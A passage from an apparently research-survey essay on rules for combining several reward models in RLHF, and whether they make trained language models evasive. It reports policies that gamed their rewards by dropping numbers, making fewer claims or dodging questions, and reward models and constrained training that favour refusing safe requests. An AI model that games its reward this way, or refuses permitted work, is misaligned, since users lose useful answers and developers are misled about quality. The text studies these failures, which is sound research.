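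Content can matter much more than tone. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, built pairs of sound and harmful advice matched for length and hedging, so that neither feature could reveal which advice was harmful. A leading open reward model scored the sound advice higher in all 799 test pairs, by 37 points on average. When two sound medical answers differed in politeness, the average gap was only about 1 point. This second comparison tested politeness rather than hedging, but it suggests that a change of tone would rarely make up for harmful content that the reward model detects.

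Their experiment also shows that the size of a score gap means little by itself. After further training on 1,000 pairs that trained it to favour politeness, the reward model still ranked the sound advice higher in about 90% of the test pairs, but its average gap had shrunk from 37 points to 3. Two reward models can therefore rank most answers alike while the spread of their scores differs twelvefold, and any rule that takes the lowest score or penalises variance is sensitive to that difference.

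### Refusals divide both raters and reward models

One of the contested prompts in Zhang and colleagues' data asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response declined, and the other called the question fascinating and discussed it. Raters also split when both responses refused a request, for example when one corrected the user's premise and the other made a general remark about privilege and oppression.

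To see which responses an automatic judge would favour, the researchers gave a language model the contested pairs that came from a set of potentially harmful prompts. Compliance beat refusal in 68% of comparisons and lost in 18%. Among refusals, the kind of refusal mattered even more:

| Feature of the refusal | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% |
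| Suggests some other solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
| States flatly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% |

A refusal that offers an alternative can score far better than a bare one. The judge favoured referring users to a professional, although this lowered the reward from simulated users who wanted encouragement. For ambiguous requests, it also scored answers that covered several interpretations higher (8.48 out of 10 on average) than replies that asked the user to clarify (6.94).

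Standard reward models barely distinguish such disputes from agreement. In one of the datasets, annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed and 0.86 when most called a tie. Training on every annotator's rating instead of the combined one didn't make the model better at identifying disputes. These figures cover all causes of disagreement, not only refusals, but they suggest that an ordinary reward model will score a disputed refusal well above or well below the alternative answer.

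Reward models that predict a range of opinions are better at spotting strongly contested pairs than the usual kind, which predict a single score. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the usual kind scored between 0.40 and 0.49, while the best models that predict a range scored 0.62 and 0.65 on the two datasets. A disagreement penalty based on such predictions could at least react to contested answers, which a single score doesn't show.

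Training reward models separately for helpfulness and harmlessness produces a much sharper conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained a third only on helpfulness comparisons, a third only on harmlessness comparisons, and the rest on both. One of their tests, XSTest, contains both safe requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests. The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward models scored the appropriate response higher.

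| Training comparisons | Safe request, should answer | Unsafe request, should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The harmlessness models scored refusal above a proper answer for 94% of the safe requests, so pairing one of them with a helpfulness model would produce disagreement on prompts where helpfulness and safety don't conflict. Larger safety models trained on more varied data should make this mistake less often, so the 94% figure is better evidence of the risk of narrow training data than of the error rate in current systems.

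Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the reward models. They ablated the most active tenth of the neurons for each objective by setting their output to zero. In the harmlessness models, this raised accuracy on safe requests from 5.8% to 32.8% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 98.7% to 71.2%. In the helpfulness models, ablation lowered accuracy on safe requests by 21 points and raised it on unsafe ones by 16. They conclude that these neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. However, all four changes are towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and the scores also bunched closer to zero. The ablations may simply have damaged the reward models' ability to tell the responses apart.

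Their other tests give better evidence of a conflict. About half of the neurons identified for the two objectives overlapped, compared with 30% expected by chance. In the models trained on both objectives, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the model trained on both. The two sources tended to push accuracy in opposite directions on safety tasks, but there was almost no pattern on helpfulness tasks. Training one reward model on both objectives therefore leaves the conflict to be settled inside that model, where an aggregation rule has no access to it.

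### Which pairs would both accept a middle answer

A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model are the pair most likely to both score a noncommittal answer highly, if the answer is bland and not openly hesitant. A fluent overview of household chemicals could score nearly as well for helpfulness as one that names the products, and a harmlessness model would find little in it to penalise. A polite redirection, such as advice to call a poison control centre, could also score well with both. A reply that began "I'm not sure, but" would probably lose points for helpfulness. The harmlessness score is the least well-supported part of this inference, because XSTest compares answers with refusals and has nothing in between. A developer could check this by scoring these three kinds of answer with both reward models before training.

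Several copies of one reward model, by contrast, learn from the same data, so they probably share most of its biases. Even with different training, all five models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedges. If every copy gives a hedged answer a low score, taking the minimum does not remove the penalty. If every copy overrates a vague answer, a conflict-averse rule makes the problem worse only when the copies disagree more about the specific answer than about the vague one.

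When groups of raters want different things, much depends on what a compromise answer would look like. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. Gârbacea argues in one place that averaging produces responses that partly satisfy everyone, and in another that a middle position may satisfy neither side. The first would mean a moderate $a$ and the second a low one, and the paper has no data to show which is right. A direct answer followed by one relevant caveat might please both groups, but it would hardly be evasive.

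A middle answer seems less likely to win when the raters are opposed political groups. In the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, simulated users mainly rewarded agreement and gave lower scores to cautious answers and refusals. They liked answers with a "however", but it introduced an argument for their own side, so the same answer couldn't please their opponents. A neutral answer would probably score lower with each group than an answer that agreed with that group. It could still win under the per-answer minimum if both groups preferred it to an answer from the other side, but we can't tell from the regression whether they would.

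The middle answer does worst when one of the scorers checks for a correct result. If a mathematics problem has a single numerical answer, a reply that discusses possible approaches but never gives a number fails the check and scores 0, so $a$ is 0 for the checker. The per-answer minimum then gives the noncommittal reply no advantage over a wrong answer, however well the other reward model rates its style.

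## Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

Researchers began using the per-answer minimum and the disagreement penalty in language-model training to protect against reward-model errors. They apply these rules to an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same purpose, and treat a low score from one model as a warning that the others may have overrated the answer. The next section covers rules that combine different goals, such as helpfulness and safety.

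An ensemble helps because training tends to find a reward model's mistakes. If one reward model gives off-topic replies high scores, a policy trained on that model alone will learn to go off topic. Suppose five reward models each overrate a bad answer one time in ten, and their errors are independent. All five overrate the same answer only once in 100,000, so taking the lowest score catches almost every mistake. If the five models make exactly the same mistakes, the lowest score is still too high one time in ten.

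Coste and colleagues were the first to study these rules for RLHF. They call taking the lowest score for each answer "worst-case optimisation", and subtracting a variance penalty, with its size again set by $k$, "uncertainty-weighted optimisation". Under these rules, an ensemble whose reward models all serve the same purpose would favour vague answers only if their scores differed more for specific ones. No published experiment seems to have measured whether they do.

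### The original experiment

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, in place of human judgement so that they had a "true" reward to check against. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the reward model picked the better one. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five differed only in the random starting values of the layer that produces the score and in the order of the data.

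The first test was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Ensembles raised the final true reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Most of this gain came from using five models instead of one, since simply averaging their scores also did well. But with noisy labels, averaging eventually led to over-optimisation, while taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty of $k=0.5$ did not.

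In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation took a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the policy perform much worse.

The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the policy's answers. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of $k=0.1$. This is direct evidence that a disagreement penalty steers a trained policy away from answers on which the reward models disagree. That was desirable here because the disagreement came from error.

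Coste and colleagues printed sample answers to two prompts but did not count hedges, refusals or missing details. One prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained on the minimum score put the airport 43 miles away, priced the trip at $110 and listed the Aquarium of the Pacific, which is in California, as a nearby attraction. The policy trained with the variance penalty placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. These answers make many specific claims, several of them false, and would have been better with some hedging. They show no sign of blandness, though two harmless prompts and a small language model are weak evidence.

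### Giving the scores a common zero

The arbitrary zero points that could decide the result in the three-answer example also affect ensembles, because they can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose two reward models agree that one answer is a point better than another, but the first scores them 2 and 1 while the second scores them −3 and −4. The minimum is −3 and −4, so the second model alone determines the reward, and the first cannot correct its mistakes. On another prompt, the offset between the models may be reversed, so that the first determines the reward. The ensemble then arbitrarily picks one reward model per prompt. The mean or any other weighted sum avoids this problem.

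The variance penalty can also favour one answer over another just because a meaningless constant was added to one reward model's scores. Suppose two reward models, on a common scale, would score one answer (2, 1) and another (1, 2). The answers have the same mean and the same variance. If the first model adds 5 to both of its scores, they become (7, 1) and (6, 2). The means are still equal, at 4, but the variances are now 9 and 4. With a penalty of $k=0.5$, the first answer gets −0.5 and the second gets 2.

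Eisenstein and colleagues limit these offsets with the training penalty mentioned earlier, which is

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer in a pair, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\eta=0.01$. Because all members of the ensemble learn from the same pairs, they end up with roughly the same zero for each prompt. Subtracting each model's overall average is a simpler correction, but it isn't enough. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that offsets specific to a prompt can survive it and inflate the measured disagreement.

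### Small gains over the plain mean

Eisenstein and colleagues also built more varied ensembles. They trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two of the largest, from different pretraining runs, scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed 60% of the time.

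The table gives results for the largest reward models, with five in each ensemble. Each ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts or the best of 32 assistant replies. A win means that an even larger reward model scored the choice above an ordinary answer from the starting model.

| Reward models | Rule | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 85.3% | 77.9% |
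| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean − standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using five reward models with different pretraining instead of one gained 4.7 points on summaries, while taking the minimum score instead of the mean lost 1.7. The minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries (72.7% against 72.1%) with the smallest reward models, whose individual errors were probably larger. The researchers judged the minimum inferior overall, and their reinforcement-learning results cover only the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

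Afrin and Shihab found an equally small difference. They used five judge models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement each picked a correct answer to 13 problems, compared with 12 for the mean and 9 for the best single judge. Only 3% of the sampled answers were correct, so the test had little chance of showing a difference between the rules.

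Their theory explains why adding reward models may help less than expected. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. In one test with real judges, four were worth about 1.5.

Disagreement between reward models gives no information about the errors they all share. If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount $h$ and every model's error were lower by $h$, every score would stay the same, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether five models agree because they are right or because they are wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab did not measure hedging, and a noncommittal answer to one of their mathematics problems would have counted as wrong.

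### How summaries lost their numbers

Among ensemble studies, Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to measuring blandness in their third task. They trained a policy to summarise news articles, using reward models that scored whether the article supported the summary. As training went on, the summaries quickly became shorter and the share of numbers in them fell, with each of the five reward models and with the ensemble.

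A reward for factual support encourages vagueness even if the scores are perfect. An article that supports "the shop sold 412 bicycles in March" also supports "the shop sold many bicycles", but an article that supports the second sentence may not support the first. Leaving out the number would therefore never lower the score from a perfect scorer, and it removes the risk that an imperfect one might mark the precise sentence down by mistake.

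The ensemble in the published plots used the mean, so an aversion to disagreement cannot explain the lost numbers. Averaging preserved an incentive that all five reward models shared. The researchers suggest that the models all reward the simple strategy of writing short summaries, which would also explain why ensembles helped little on this task. Other shared biases had different effects. Training for helpfulness raised the share of replies that contained lists from roughly 8% in the human comparison data to about 50%, and training on preferences between Reddit summaries doubled the length of the summaries. Whether an ensemble produces shorter or longer answers therefore depends on what its members reward.

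A newer experiment produced the same loss of content without an ensemble. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two language models with a reward of 1 if an answer contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. In early runs with the larger model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, which showed the need for a fixed penalty for extremely short answers. Even with that penalty, the models learned to say less. In the table, coverage is a score from 0 to 1 for how many of the important points an answer includes.

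| Language model | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |

A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement could come from making fewer claims. If all claims are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a 20.6% chance that 19.4 claims are all supported means that each is supported about 92% of the time. At that reliability, 8.6 claims would all be supported 50% of the time, close to the 51.2% measured. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 32%, which would account for a little over half of the rise to 41.2%. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, so the result is only approximate, but it suggests that the model that went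 from 19.4 claims to 8.6 improved mostly by claiming less.

This reward works like a minimum over sentences. One unsupported sentence determines the whole answer's score, so every extra sentence is another chance to fail. When Wang and colleagues moved half the weight to coverage, the number of claims rose to 23.0 for Qwen and 17.3 for the other model.

### What a run with the minimum would add

One more run of the summary experiment could test the hypothesis about conflict-averse rules. A researcher could train one policy on the mean of the five scores and another on the minimum, stop both at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and count the numbers in each policy's summaries. The factuality models suit this test because they were trained on labels for individual examples, not comparisons, so their scores have no arbitrary offset for each prompt.

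The result would depend on where the reward models disagree. If five scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest falls on average 1.16 standard deviations below the distribution's mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for a summary with numbers and 0.2 for one without. Taking the minimum then lowers the first summary's score by 1.16 points and the second's by 0.23, so the summary with numbers needs an average score 0.93 points higher to tie. A variance penalty with $k=0.5$ would require a lead of about 0.4 points, and averaging would require none. If the models disagree equally about both summaries, taking the minimum removes no more numbers than averaging does.

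Before training anything, researchers could delete the numbers from a few hundred summaries and check whether the five scores move closer together. If they do, training on the minimum score should produce blander summaries than training on the mean. If the scores spread further apart, training on the minimum should favour keeping the numbers.

### How strong the penalty should be

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain and imagine an adversary who may shift its probability distribution towards low values, at a price $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. For $M$ reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_M$, the reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

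$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ falls to zero, because nothing then limits the change. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so the penalty $k$ should be $1/(2\beta)$.

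If $\beta$ is also the KL penalty that holds the policy near its starting model, the recommended disagreement penalty is far stronger than those researchers have used. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in their reinforcement-learning runs, which would imply $k=50$, at least a hundred times the values of 0.5 and 0.1 that they reported for $k$. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for both purposes only for simplicity, and say the two values need not match. Still, the good results with mild penalties don't show that a policy's answers would stay specific under a penalty of the recommended size.

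Strong variance penalties also approximate the full formula poorly when a few reward models score an answer low and the rest score it high. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0. With $\beta=0.05$, the full formula gives 0.08, just above the lowest score, while the variance version gives −0.8, below every individual score. With only five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, so which answers are penalised depends partly on chance. The paper is theoretical and reports no trained policy.

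### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A disagreement penalty needs several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalises uncertainty with only one. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so the method subtracts the error from the answer's score.

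On school mathematics problems, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers it chose from rose to 512. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, the reward model's choices were correct 1.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ignoring it and choosing the most familiar answer.

In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. It showed its working and ended with a number in the requested format, so it was shorter without being vaguer. The researchers give no overall figures for length, hedging or refusal.

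The penalty favours different kinds of answer depending on which answers are typical. A typical answer to a mathematics problem ends in a number. On a contested political question, the starting model's typical answer might be a survey of opposing views, and the same penalty would then favour a noncommittal reply. The method doesn't require the reward models to conflict, so this would be a preference for familiar answers, and it could occur with a single reward model.

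Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, question whether staying close to familiar behaviour is safe. They first trained three copies of a model, holding each to its starting point with a different strength, and then trained all three further on the average score of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 for the loosest copy to 43.0 and then 145.8 for the tightest. Their explanation is shaky. It requires the more tightly held copies to give less varied output, but the measured entropy was nearly the same in all three, and the paper's own derivation implies that entropy rises as the hold tightens. The experiment also used the average score throughout, so it doesn't test taking the lowest score.

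### Answers that every model would give

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies a minimum to policies rather than to reward models. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the data using direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. After correcting for prompt offsets, it gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it.

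Taking the minimum probability across policies could favour generic wording. In an invented example, three policies give a specific answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, and each gives a generic answer 0.2. Averaging makes the specific answer about 1.6 times as likely as the generic one. Taking the minimum makes the generic answer four times as likely as the specific one, because it compares 0.2 with 0.05. The effect would reverse if the policies agreed more about the specific answer.

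The strict minimum rejected too many sampled answers. Barla and colleagues found that subtracting 0.1 standard deviations from the mean worked better, although their theory calls for subtracting about 1.4 with three policies. A faster version that combines the policies token by token (roughly word by word) beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival methods. These win rates come from an automatic evaluator, and the paper doesn't report how specific the answers were or how often the models refused. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges choose vague answers more often than people do, so a high win rate doesn't rule out bland answers.

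Barla and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, using disagreement to make the model decline to answer. Their sampling procedure takes longer when the policies share no likely answer, so the model could reply "I do not know" after a set number of failed attempts. That reply would be warranted if the policies disagreed because none of them could answer correctly. If they had learned different but acceptable ways to answer, the reply would withhold information that each of them could have given.

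## Soft minimums, thresholds and safety constraints

Developers expect a helpfulness model and a safety model to conflict on some prompts, unlike copies of one reward model, which they expect to agree. Simply adding the two scores lets a dangerous answer offset its low safety score by being very helpful. Several rules limit this offsetting but are less strict than a hard minimum. They give low scores more weight, require one score to stay within a limit, or withhold credit for one goal until the answer meets another.

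### A steeper price for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their rule from economics. The Inada conditions describe a consumer for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece is worth less. The Inada transformation treats a reward score $r$ in a similar way on either side of a threshold $\tau$. In the version that did best in their tests, it is

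$$\mathrm{IRT}(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau\\ b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

with $\tau=0$ and a slope of $b=2$ below the threshold. They applied it only to the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged.

Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1.5 for both. The plain sum is 3 for each. With the transformation, the first gets $5-4=1$ and the second gets $1.5+\ln 2.5\approx2.4$, so the balanced answer scores higher.

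The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, once with this rule and once with the plain sum. A larger Gemma model then compared the answers. It preferred the Inada model's answers in 75% of the untied comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

In the printed examples, the model trained on the plain sum gives the evasive answers. When a user asked how to check whether a surge protector still works, it replied that it did not understand the question and was not a doctor. The Inada model suggested plugging the protector in to see if it lights up. Asked about the actress Suzanne Somers, the plain-sum model apologised for not knowing much about her. The Inada model named her best-known sitcom but got her character's name wrong.

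### The run that dodged the questions

The researchers also removed one half of the transformation at a time. The table shows each model's win rate against the plain-sum model, excluding ties, and how often the two tied.

| Treatment of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins | Ties | Helpfulness wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above 0, double slope below | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
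| Logarithm only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Double slope only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

With the logarithm alone, the model lost about half of all helpfulness comparisons and won about 4%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues looked at its answers and attributed the drop to "very pronounced punting behavior", meaning it dodged the questions. The paper includes none of those answers. This seems to be the most direct published observation of evasion after a change in the shape of a reward, but it came from the milder of the two rules.

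The shape of the reward doesn't explain this. Under the plain sum, one extra point of harmlessness adds one point of reward. With the logarithm alone, it adds one point below the threshold and less than one above it. If a dodge scores 3 for harmlessness and a direct answer scores 1, the dodge's advantage shrinks from 2 points to $\ln 4-\ln 2\approx0.7$. So if dodging raises the harmlessness score, as the researchers report, the best policy under the logarithm should dodge no more than the best policy under the plain sum. Doubling the slope below the threshold should, if anything, encourage dodging. But the models trained with the logarithm dodged more than those trained with the plain sum, and doubling the slope reduced dodging.

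Variation between training runs is a likelier explanation. Five of the researchers' many other runs only added a constant to one of the scores, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Yet these models won between 47% and 75% of the decided comparisons with the plain-sum model on harmlessness, and between 51% and 67% on helpfulness. One of them scored 75% and 52%, exactly matching the headline result of the Inada transformation, so that gain could be due to chance.

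The 7% helpfulness figure is far outside that range, so something went wrong in that run. But under the logarithm-only rule, helpfulness was 34% with a threshold of −10, 52% at −1, 7% at 0 and 59% at 5. A real effect of the rule's shape would probably vary more smoothly with the threshold. Repeating the 7% run with several random seeds would show whether the evasive answers recur.

### Turning a sum into an "and"

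A similar rule has a clearer justification and a more careful test. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer "good" on some property if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r-r^{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the probability that an answer is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

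$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The researchers give an example with two answers. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties. The second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores have the same total because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases ($9\times9$ and $0.818\times99$). But the chance of beating the reference on both properties is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ for the first and $0.45\times0.99\approx0.45$ for the second. With a KL penalty of 1, the new rule therefore multiplies the first answer's odds against the second by about 1.8, while the raw sum leaves them unchanged.

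A middle answer wins more easily under this rule than under the equal-weight sum, but less easily than under a hard minimum. Suppose compliance scores 2 points above the helpfulness reference and 2 below the safety reference, and refusal does the reverse. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, the middle answer wins if $a$ is above about 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the equal-weight sum. As these 2-point gaps grow, the threshold falls towards 0.25. It can fall further if the reference scores are very low.

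Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median answer on both properties. At the same KL divergence, their rule for combining rewards won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, and each answer's two scores were usually closer together. Close scores could come from a very good answer or from a vague, inoffensive one. Beating the median for helpfulness should exclude the emptiest replies, but reward models often rate vague answers as highly as specific ones. The researchers did not count hedges or missing details in these runs.

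The paper does measure one kind of deflection, in runs trained on harmlessness alone. The model trained on the raw score often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, and the transformed score made this much less common. The transformation flattened scores well above the reference, which in these runs was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", so excessive caution earned less extra reward. However, the paper gives no refusal rate, and a stock refusal would itself have counted as roughly good enough.

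This result is further evidence that the logarithm did not cause the evasive answers in the Inada run. The log-sigmoid curve has nearly the same shape, with a slope close to 1 well below the reference and a falling slope above it. The important difference may be how the reference is set. Wang and colleagues set a reference for each prompt, and found that a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one threshold for all prompts, although a reward model's zero point can vary between prompts.

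### Safety as a limit

*Safe RLHF* maximises helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. Its cost model learns from comparisons of which answer is more harmful and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point of the cost score, so that unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones below.

The researchers first wrote the limit as a condition on every answer, $C(x,y)\le0$. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

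$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(x,y)]+d\le0,$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training maximises $R-\lambda C$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also read images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C,$$

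where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and an excess of 0.5, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.05. Once the average cost is within the limit, $J_C$ is negative and $\lambda$ falls, so extra caution earns less.

At any moment the policy is therefore training on a weighted sum, which gives the middle answer no advantage. In the three-answer example, suppose the limit requires an average safety score of at least 0.9. A policy that complies 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time meets it, with an average helpfulness of 0.1. As with the minimum of averages, giving the middle answer more often lowers the sum of the two averages when $a$ is below 0.5. The policy would then be less helpful at the same average safety, so a strict limit on the average produces refusals rather than hedges.

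By contrast, *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on every answer as a penalty that grows without bound for unsafe answers. This rules out full compliance in the example, and the middle answer beats refusal if $a$ is above 0 and the middle answer counts as safe. Unlike the minimum, the limit stops rewarding safety once an answer passes. Suppose the limit is a safety score of 0.5, a specific answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and a vague one scores 0.7 for both. Both pass, so the limit favours the specific answer because it is more helpful, while the minimum favours the vague one.

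### Does the limit cause overcaution?

Paunova claims that hard safety constraints can cause over-refusal. A possible cause is the cost model, which, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), may react to trigger words and treat safe text as harmful.

*Safe RLHF* gives some reason to doubt that safety constraints train evasive answers. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the model's answers more helpful than before. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its safety and improved its helpfulness. The paper also compared its adjustable weight on cost, $\lambda$, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Fixed weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight. In theory, a fixed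 weight equal to the final $\lambda$ would have the same best policy, so the advantage may lie in finding a good weight during training.

None of this measures over-refusal. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the original study judged both helpfulness and safety on the same risky prompts. Such prompts can't show how often a model refuses harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

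The method could still cause over-refusal because it uses one $\lambda$ for all prompts. Suppose dangerous prompts have pushed $\lambda$ up to 3, and on a harmless request the cost model wrongly scores a direct answer 0.2 and scores a refusal −0.3. The refusal then gains $3\times0.5=1.5$ points over the direct answer, and it wins unless the direct answer's helpfulness score is at least that much higher. If the method instead limited the cost of every answer, the same mistake would rule out the direct answer completely, because its cost is above 0. In the third round, the cost model in *Safe RLHF* labelled 85.88% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so it got about one in seven wrong.

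Comparisons between trained models don't isolate the effect of the constraint either. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) found that training on safety preferences can raise over-refusal above the base model's rate, but the methods it compared, including Safe RLHF-V, also differ in their data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even models trained on correct labels may still refuse harmless requests.

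A constraint can also discourage refusals. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires a high probability of refusal on unsafe prompts and a low one on each safe prompt. It detects refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot", so a model could satisfy both conditions while answering safe prompts vaguely.

### Giving less weight to scattered ratings

Safety can itself consist of many rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate answers against ten such rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when every possible rating occurs equally often. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer people preferred, with a correlation as strong as −0.96 on one dataset. ENCORE therefore gives rule $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-H_i/2}$, where $H_i$ is its entropy.

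ENCORE sets each rule's weight from how that rule's ratings spread across many answers, whereas a disagreement penalty depends on how several scores differ on a single answer. Once the weights are set, ENCORE is an ordinary weighted sum. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 would get weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. In the three-answer example, these weights would raise the middle answer's threshold from 0.5 to 0.62, making a noncommittal answer less likely to win.

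The researchers tested reward models on pairs from XSTest and other safety tests but did not train a policy. The table shows how often each reward model scored a proper answer above a refusal when a request sounded dangerous but was safe.

| Reward model | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 70.4% | 42.0% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 72.4% | 68.8% |

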